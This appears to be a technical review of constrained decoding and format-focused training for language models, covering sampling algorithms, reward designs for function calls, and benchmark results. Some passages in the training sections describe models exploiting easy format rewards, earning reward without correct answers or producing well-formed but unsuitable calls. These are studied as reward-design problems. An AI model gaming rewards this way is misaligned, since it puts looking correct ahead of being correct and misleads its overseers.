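JSON mode can produce endless whitespace because the mask ensures only that the text so far could still become valid, not that the model will ever finish it. If the mask blocks the prose that the model would otherwise write, a line break may be the most likely permitted token, and after several line breaks the most likely next token is often another one. A grammar that forbids or limits optional whitespace prevents this. The model can also get stuck repeating itself inside a free-text field that has no maximum length.

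In tests by Ugare and colleagues, SynCode removed all syntax errors from generated JSON, but only 96% of those from generated Python and Go. The remaining errors occurred because the model reached its token limit before finishing the program. A harness can detect these failures because the software reports why generation stopped.

Complete objects with useless content are harder to detect. When GPT-5.4-nano had to follow an XML grammar, it filled the answer field with promises to solve the problem. Requiring a number in that field would have blocked those sentences, though the model could still have written 0. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that would otherwise write 89,000, but the grammar forbids commas. After `89`, the mask blocks the comma, and the model may go on to write 890000, which is valid but ten times too large.

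### Sampling from the undistorted distribution

A mask doesn't account for how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid ending. Several algorithms try to correct this, so that valid outputs keep the relative probabilities that the model gave them. The simplest is *rejection sampling*, which discards every invalid output. It is exact but often slow. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was asked for test files for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs satisfied the paper's grammar.

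That paper uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which improves a valid output through repeated random changes:

1. Generate a complete output w under the mask.
2. Pick a position in w, keep the text before it, and generate a new ending under the mask. Call the result w′.
3. Compute the ratio r below. P is the model's own probability for a whole output without the mask, and q(w′ | w) is the probability that step 2 turns w into w′.
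4. Replace w with w′ if r is at least 1. Otherwise, replace it with probability r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a chosen number of times, then return the current output.

```
r = P(w′) · q(w | w′) / ( P(w) · q(w′ | w) )
```

In the earlier example of a broken mug, masking gave the wrong reason, `returned`, 90% of the time and the right one, `damaged`, 10%. The model's probabilities for the complete values were 0.009 for `returned` and 0.09 for `damaged`. If step 2 always starts again from the beginning, r for a change from `returned` to `damaged` is (0.09 × 0.9) / (0.009 × 0.1) = 90, so the algorithm always accepts it. It accepts the reverse change with probability 1/90. The right reason then appears 66% of the time after 10 steps and 83% after 20, and its share approaches the correct 91% as the steps continue.

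In the paper's experiments, ten steps of the new method reduced a measure of the distortion by a factor of 2 to 5 compared with masking. The researchers also gave 100 SQLite test files from each method to a program that searches for bugs by varying its inputs. After an hour, the program had covered 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code when it started with the files from masking, and 33.7% when it started with those from the best version of the new method. This shows a gain in the variety of the outputs, but not that individual answers are more often correct.

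The algorithm by Park and colleagues, *adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures*, begins as ordinary masking. Its initial estimate of the probability that a permitted token leads to a valid ending is 1 for every token. After each output, it works backwards through the text and improves these estimates, using the probability that the mask removed. After it writes `returned` once, for instance, its estimate for `re` falls to 0.01.

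Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 tasks. On one task that required a short program for editing text, the adaptive method gave 1,588 correct samples and masking gave 12. On another task, the adaptive method gave 69 and masking gave 363. The adaptive method gave correct samples 38% more often than masking on problems about loops in programs, but 73% less often on the text-editing problems that both methods could solve. On some tasks, it had barely moved towards the model's distribution after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method has to discover each kind of error separately, and that the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output.

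Sequential Monte Carlo generates several outputs in parallel under the mask. It weights each output by the product of Z over all steps, where Z is the total probability the model assigned to the permitted tokens at a step. From time to time, it drops outputs with low weights and copies those with high ones. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows why the weights work with a small example. A model writes three binary digits at random, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. Masking produces 100 half the time, and 010 and 001 a quarter of the time each. The weights are 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for each of the others, so probability times weight is 1/8 for all three, which is the probability the model gives each one without the mask.

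Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) report in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* that their method takes about as much computation as *beam search*, an older method that also develops several outputs at once. It can also enforce constraints on meaning, which could improve correctness in a way that matching the model's distribution cannot. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a method that needs less computation at each step. It draws one token, checks it, and draws again if the token is invalid, rather than checking the whole vocabulary.

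*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds up plain rejection sampling by recording which beginnings are invalid and never sampling them again. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, it still discards invalid outputs, so even its first accepted output follows the right distribution.

The table shows the results of applying all these methods to the broken mug, calculated from the probabilities in the example. The last row assumes that the method rules out every invalid continuation of the text it has tried.

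| Method | Outputs generated | Right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1 | 10% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 10 | 61% |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 11 | 66% |
| Adaptive sampling, third output | 3 | 90% |
| Plain rejection | 10 on average | 91% |
| Constrained adaptive rejection | 2 on average | 91% |

Methods that learn from earlier outputs have an advantage when a field has only three permitted values, because a few attempts cover every case. Plain rejection also does well because 10% of the model's unconstrained outputs are valid. At the rate of valid outputs in the SQLite test, plain rejection would need about 250 attempts for each valid file.

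### What a perfect correction could recover

Even a perfect version of these methods would only match rejection sampling with the same prompt, so it could not undo a loss caused by asking for the format. Removing the mask's effect would therefore recover roughly 30% of the average loss in the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested, and almost half of the loss when Qwen3-32B answered mathematics problems in JSON.

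These estimates assume that a model's valid outputs are about as accurate as its invalid ones. Developers can test this without a special decoder by sampling several unmasked outputs for each question and scoring only the valid ones. If those are no more accurate than masked outputs, a better sampling algorithm won't help.

Ten steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo require up to eleven times as much generation as masking, which is also hard to justify for a single function call. A second call that formats a finished answer requires much less generation and can recover accuracy lost to the format request. The sampling algorithms are better suited to jobs such as software testing, which need many varied outputs.

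## Trials of training models to keep a format

Unlike second calls and masks, training changes a model's parameters. A developer who can change them has two ways to teach the model a format. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to predict each token of well-formed example outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own attempts for format, content or both.

Training can improve either syntactic compliance or semantic correctness without improving the other. Small models trained on valid but random behaviour trees learned the format but little about the task, and Qwen2.5-7B followed fewer format rules after training that rewarded correct answers.

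### A small model that only formats

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SLOT*, trained small models to put another model's finished text into a given schema. The model that writes the text needs no training in formats, so it can be any model, open or closed. The training set had about 177,000 examples, each with a text, a schema and the correct JSON object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 126,000 of them, and the rest came from three public datasets.

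The researchers scored format and content separately. *Schema accuracy* is the share of outputs that parse and have exactly the keys and value types in the schema. *Content similarity* compares the meaning of each value with the reference value under the same key. If a text describes a coffee shop called Giraffe near The Rice Boat, an object that swaps the two names still counts toward schema accuracy but scores badly on content similarity. The table shows average percentages over five test sets.

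| Setting | Llama-3.2-1B: schema | Llama-3.2-1B: content | Llama-3.2-3B: schema | Llama-3.2-3B: content | Mistral-7B: schema | Mistral-7B: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 9.6 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Outlines, no training | 90.9 | 75.8 | 90.7 | 77.9 | 89.8 | 77.8 |
| XGrammar, no training | 93.9 | 78.4 | 96.4 | 80.1 | 92.2 | 80.2 |
| Training, no decoder | 88.9 | 81.7 | 94.7 | 88.7 | 98.2 | 92.9 |
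| Training and Outlines | 83.0 | 76.2 | 86.9 | 81.1 | 93.7 | 87.4 |
| Training and XGrammar | 96.2 | 89.6 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 99.5 | 94.0 |

Training improved the content more than either decoder did, and training with XGrammar was best on both measures. Part of the gain in content comes from learning the conventions of particular datasets, since three of the five test sets have matching training data. In one example, the album is called "The Quine Tapes" in the text, but the reference object uses its full title, which begins "Bootleg Series Volume 1". A model is unlikely to add those words unless it was trained on similar examples.

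Adding Outlines to the trained models lowered both averages. Almost all of the drop came from one test set of long software problem reports with deeply nested schemas, where the trained 1B model's schema accuracy fell from 52.2% to 15.4%. Wang, Shen and colleagues name timeouts as a cause. But the untrained 1B model reached 56.9% with Outlines on the same schemas, so slow compilation alone can't explain the drop. The trained model may have written longer objects, which would take more time.

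The prompt-only scores probably understate what models can do without format training, because the whole reply had to be JSON. A correct object inside a Markdown code block counted as a failure, and even Qwen-2.5-32B scored 0.1%. The best trained model's schema accuracy was 25 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the gap falls to about 9 points without one dataset on which Sonnet scored only 11.8%.

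### How a wrong call earns a reward

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, used reinforcement learning to teach function calls. The model had to write its reasoning, its calls and any reply to the user in separate marked sections. One part of the reward is for this layout, and the other is for the calls:

```
R         = R_format + R_correct
R_format  = 1 if the required sections appear in the right order, otherwise 0
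R_correct = 6 · (points earned / points possible) − 3
```

A single call earns one point for the correct function name, up to one point for the argument names, and one point for each correct value. The score for argument names is the number of names the call shares with the reference, divided by the number that appear in either.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) objected in *MATCH* that a call to the wrong function can still earn points for its arguments. Their *gated* score counts each part of a call only if the earlier parts are right. The right function name earns 0.4, exactly the right set of argument names adds 0.3, and exactly the right values add another 0.3. A small extra term rewards the layout.

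Applying both formulas to the $18.50 refund shows how much reward a wrong call can receive. The table assumes the layout is correct and omits MATCH's extra term.

| Call | ToolRL reward (−3 to 4) | MATCH score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 1 |
| Right, plus an invented field | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Refund of $37 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Charges the customer $18.50 instead | 2.5 | 0 |
| Wrong order number and wrong amount | 1 | 0.7 |

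ToolRL's reward gives a higher score to a call with an invented field than to one that refunds the wrong amount, $37, while MATCH's score ranks them the other way. ToolRL's ranking suits a harness that drops unknown fields, since the call with the invented field would then do the right thing. MATCH's ranking suits a harness that rejects calls with unknown fields, but the call it scores higher would pay out the wrong amount.

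Both methods use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely, so whether it reinforces the $37 refund depends on the other attempts. In a group of four, a $37 refund has an advantage of 1.73 if the other three calls score −2. A correct refund has the same advantage if the other three calls are $37 refunds.

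### Changing the weights and their timing

Qian and colleagues also tried three other ways to weight format and correctness. One gave both a maximum of 1. Another started the same way but switched abruptly to favouring correctness after 30 training steps. The last made this shift gradually. The table shows overall accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Model | Original weights | Equal maximum | Abrupt switch | Gradual shift |
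|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 51.8% | 50.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

The paper reports one score per setting, so differences of one to three points may be due to chance. The 1.5B model's scores fell by more than that, mostly because of requests that none of the available functions suited. The model correctly made no call for 56% of these requests with the original weights, but for only 16% with an equal maximum and 11% with the abrupt switch. More weight on form may have taught it to produce a well-formed call whatever the request.

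When Qian and colleagues rewarded content only if every call was exactly right, instead of giving partial credit, accuracy fell for all three models, by 9.5 points for the smallest. A likely reason is that if all attempts in a group fail, they get the same reward, so training can't favor the ones that were closer to correct.

A gated reward still gives some partial credit. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored 57.4% on the Berkeley leaderboard with an all-or-nothing reward, 60.1% with ToolRL's reward and 62.9% with the gated reward. On API-Bank, the scores were 64.8%, 65.3% and 72.2%, in the same order. Changing the gated reward's weights moved the API-Bank score only between 69.3% and 72.5%, so the order of the gates seems to matter more than the exact weights.

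Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, repeated ToolRL's training and reported accuracy and layout separately, averaged over five runs.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | Right layout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO, as in ToolRL | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

In the third version, training made the model much better at choosing functions and arguments, but the model never produced the required layout. Training therefore led to correct but invalid outputs, even though the reward included a point for layout. A possible reason is that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. If four attempts differ only in layout, the division gives that difference full weight. Without the division, layout counts for little beside a correctness score with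 a range of six points.

The method in the last row calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them, so the layout reward has its own influence in every group. With this model, the method scored 2.6 points higher on accuracy and 4.3 points higher on layout than ordinary GRPO. The gains were smaller with a 3B model.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that models maximise an easy reward first, almost regardless of its weight. They studied this with a reward for keeping responses within a length limit. When they gave that reward only for correct answers, a 7B model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. They did not test this rule on formats, where it would give no format reward to a correctly formatted but wrong call. Format does seem to be an easy reward, since *RL-Struct* (2025) reports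 that its model learned structure before content.

### Paying nothing for unusable outputs

Several projects from 2026 set the whole reward to zero if an output is unusable. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), agents had to deliver files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. Some wrote plain Markdown under a Word file name, and a scoring model that received only the text could still give them partial credit. To prevent this, the content score was multiplied by 1 if the file was valid and by 0 otherwise. A small Gemma 4 model's training reward rose steadily with this check but collapsed after step 40 without it.

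Two document-reading systems, *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) and *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), also give a score of zero to outputs that no program can decode and graded credit to the rest. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* also checks for undeclared fields and for outputs that decode only after repair. Such checks would penalise the habits that Ronacher suspects models learn from a forgiving harness.

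Studies differ on how much to reward format. In contrast to ToolRL's results, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small Gemma 4 model needed a high format reward to reduce the risk of collapse. A high format reward also lets a model get more of the total reward without answering correctly. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), for example, lists 2.0 points for a correct answer to a word problem and up to 1.7 for features such as the right tags and the presence of a number.

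A bug in the scoring program can reward the wrong format. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), a schema required an identifier to be a string, but the reward function compared it with an integer. A 1.7B model that followed the schema did not receive the bonus that a 4B model received.

### Training for meaning and structure in Markdown

In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) trained four models to reorganise documents in Markdown, weighting meaning and structure equally. The meaning score compares the output with a reference document. For the structure score, a language model summarises both documents and a program compares the summaries. A broken table or an unclosed code block hardly changes a summary, so this score is a weak measure of syntax.

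Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised the meaning score, which started above 0.93 for every model, by 0.007 to 0.018. The structure score changed by less than 0.01. Wang, Zhou and Ding conclude that there is an inherent trade-off between meaning and structure, but their evidence is weak. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the smallest model's meaning score by 0.012 and raised its structure score by 0.0001, while Qwen3-8B improved slightly on both. The researchers recommend that future rewards use programs that check the Markdown directly.

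### Schemas the model has not seen

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 schemas and kept 3,746 for testing. Their validator's reward is the share of an output's tokens that are correct under the schema, so an object with one late mistake still gets most of the reward. A learned reward model adds a second score. The basic task accepts any object that fits the schema, so a refund of $0 for an invented order would get full marks from the validator. Other tasks require a field to follow an instruction or contain a given string.

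The table compares each model before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The last two columns cover word problems and general-knowledge questions that the models answered inside a schema.

| Model | Unseen schemas | Berkeley function calls | Word problems | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5% | 24.1% | 95.9% | 71.8% |
| – fine-tuned | 60.6% | 52.7% | 89.5% | 67.0% |
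| – reinforcement learning | 79.7% | 70.1% | 90.9% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.5% | 35.7% | 81.0% | 62.4% |
| – fine-tuned | 56.5% | 64.1% | 82.9% | 61.5% |
| – reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 57.0% | 84.2% | 58.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped with unseen schemas, although the training and test schemas came from the same sources, so some test schemas may resemble the training ones. In a shorter run with the 3B model, letting the model write comments about the structure before each field raised the score from 31.2% to 44.9%.

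Part of the 8B model's gain in function calls came from learning the test's JSON format. Before training, it got 0.4% of simple calls right in that format, but 65% in its own tool-call format. After reinforcement learning, it got 72% right in JSON. The 3B model did better with fine-tuning, which included 50,000 tool-calling examples, than with reinforcement learning, although the paper calls the reinforcement learning version superior. Some scores for answers inside schemas also fell, by 5 points on word problems for the 8B model and by 4 points on knowledge for the 3B model. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) adds a language model to judge content because rewards for form cannot detect generic filler.

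Transfer also depends on how varied the training schemas are. When Wang, Shen and colleagues trained on the three public datasets alone, schema accuracy was 92% to 100% on those datasets but 11% to 34% on the two unseen ones. When they trained only on the synthetic examples, which cover 30 industries and ten levels of complexity, schema accuracy was 95% to 99% on one unseen dataset and 55% to 88% on the other. Language models wrote both the synthetic schemas and those in the unseen datasets, so the two groups may resemble each other.

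Content transferred less well than format. Mistral-7B had almost perfect schema accuracy on restaurant descriptions whether it was trained on the public datasets, which include such descriptions, or on the synthetic examples. Its content similarity was 97.8% with the public datasets and 85.4% with the synthetic examples.

### Whether one format makes others harder

Training a model on one format might make it worse at others. None of these trials tests this directly by training copies of a model on JSON, XML or both and then measuring the syntactic compliance and semantic correctness of their output in a third format.

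Some results show that narrow training can make a model worse. In Qian and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 examples lowered its Berkeley score from 42.0% to 36.5%, and its accuracy on questions that required web searches from 69.6% to 30.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same examples raised the scores to 58.4% and 72.0%. But *FinToolSyn* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial tools and reports a gain of 3.9 points on the Berkeley leaderboard, with general reasoning scores within 2 points of the original model's.

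Developers also disagree about how much practice with a format is useful. *ACLArena* (2026) converts all its training data to one tool-call format, reasoning that several notations for the same operation make learning harder to transfer, but it does not present this as a measured result. In *TempoBench* (2025), every training example ended with a similar JSON block, and training on all of these blocks drew the model's capacity away from the reasoning before them. To avoid this, *TempoBench* trained on the block in only a small fraction of examples, and over 93% of the outputs still parsed.

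### Closed models with undisclosed training

Training is a plausible reason why most of the recent closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or no accuracy when they had to use a format. The trials on open models don't confirm this, because they compared formatted outputs only with other formatted outputs. None included a free-form baseline, so none measured the format tax before and after training.

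GPT-5.4-nano resisted the format tax in enforced JSON but not in XML, which is still the best clue about its training. The result comes from only one model, though, and does not show whether OpenAI used fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or some other method.

Outside researchers could learn more by testing closed models on a newly invented notation about as long and complex as JSON. If the models lost accuracy in that notation, practice with familiar formats would be the likely reason they don't lose it in JSON. If the loss stayed near zero, the models would seem to have a more general ability to keep content and format separate.
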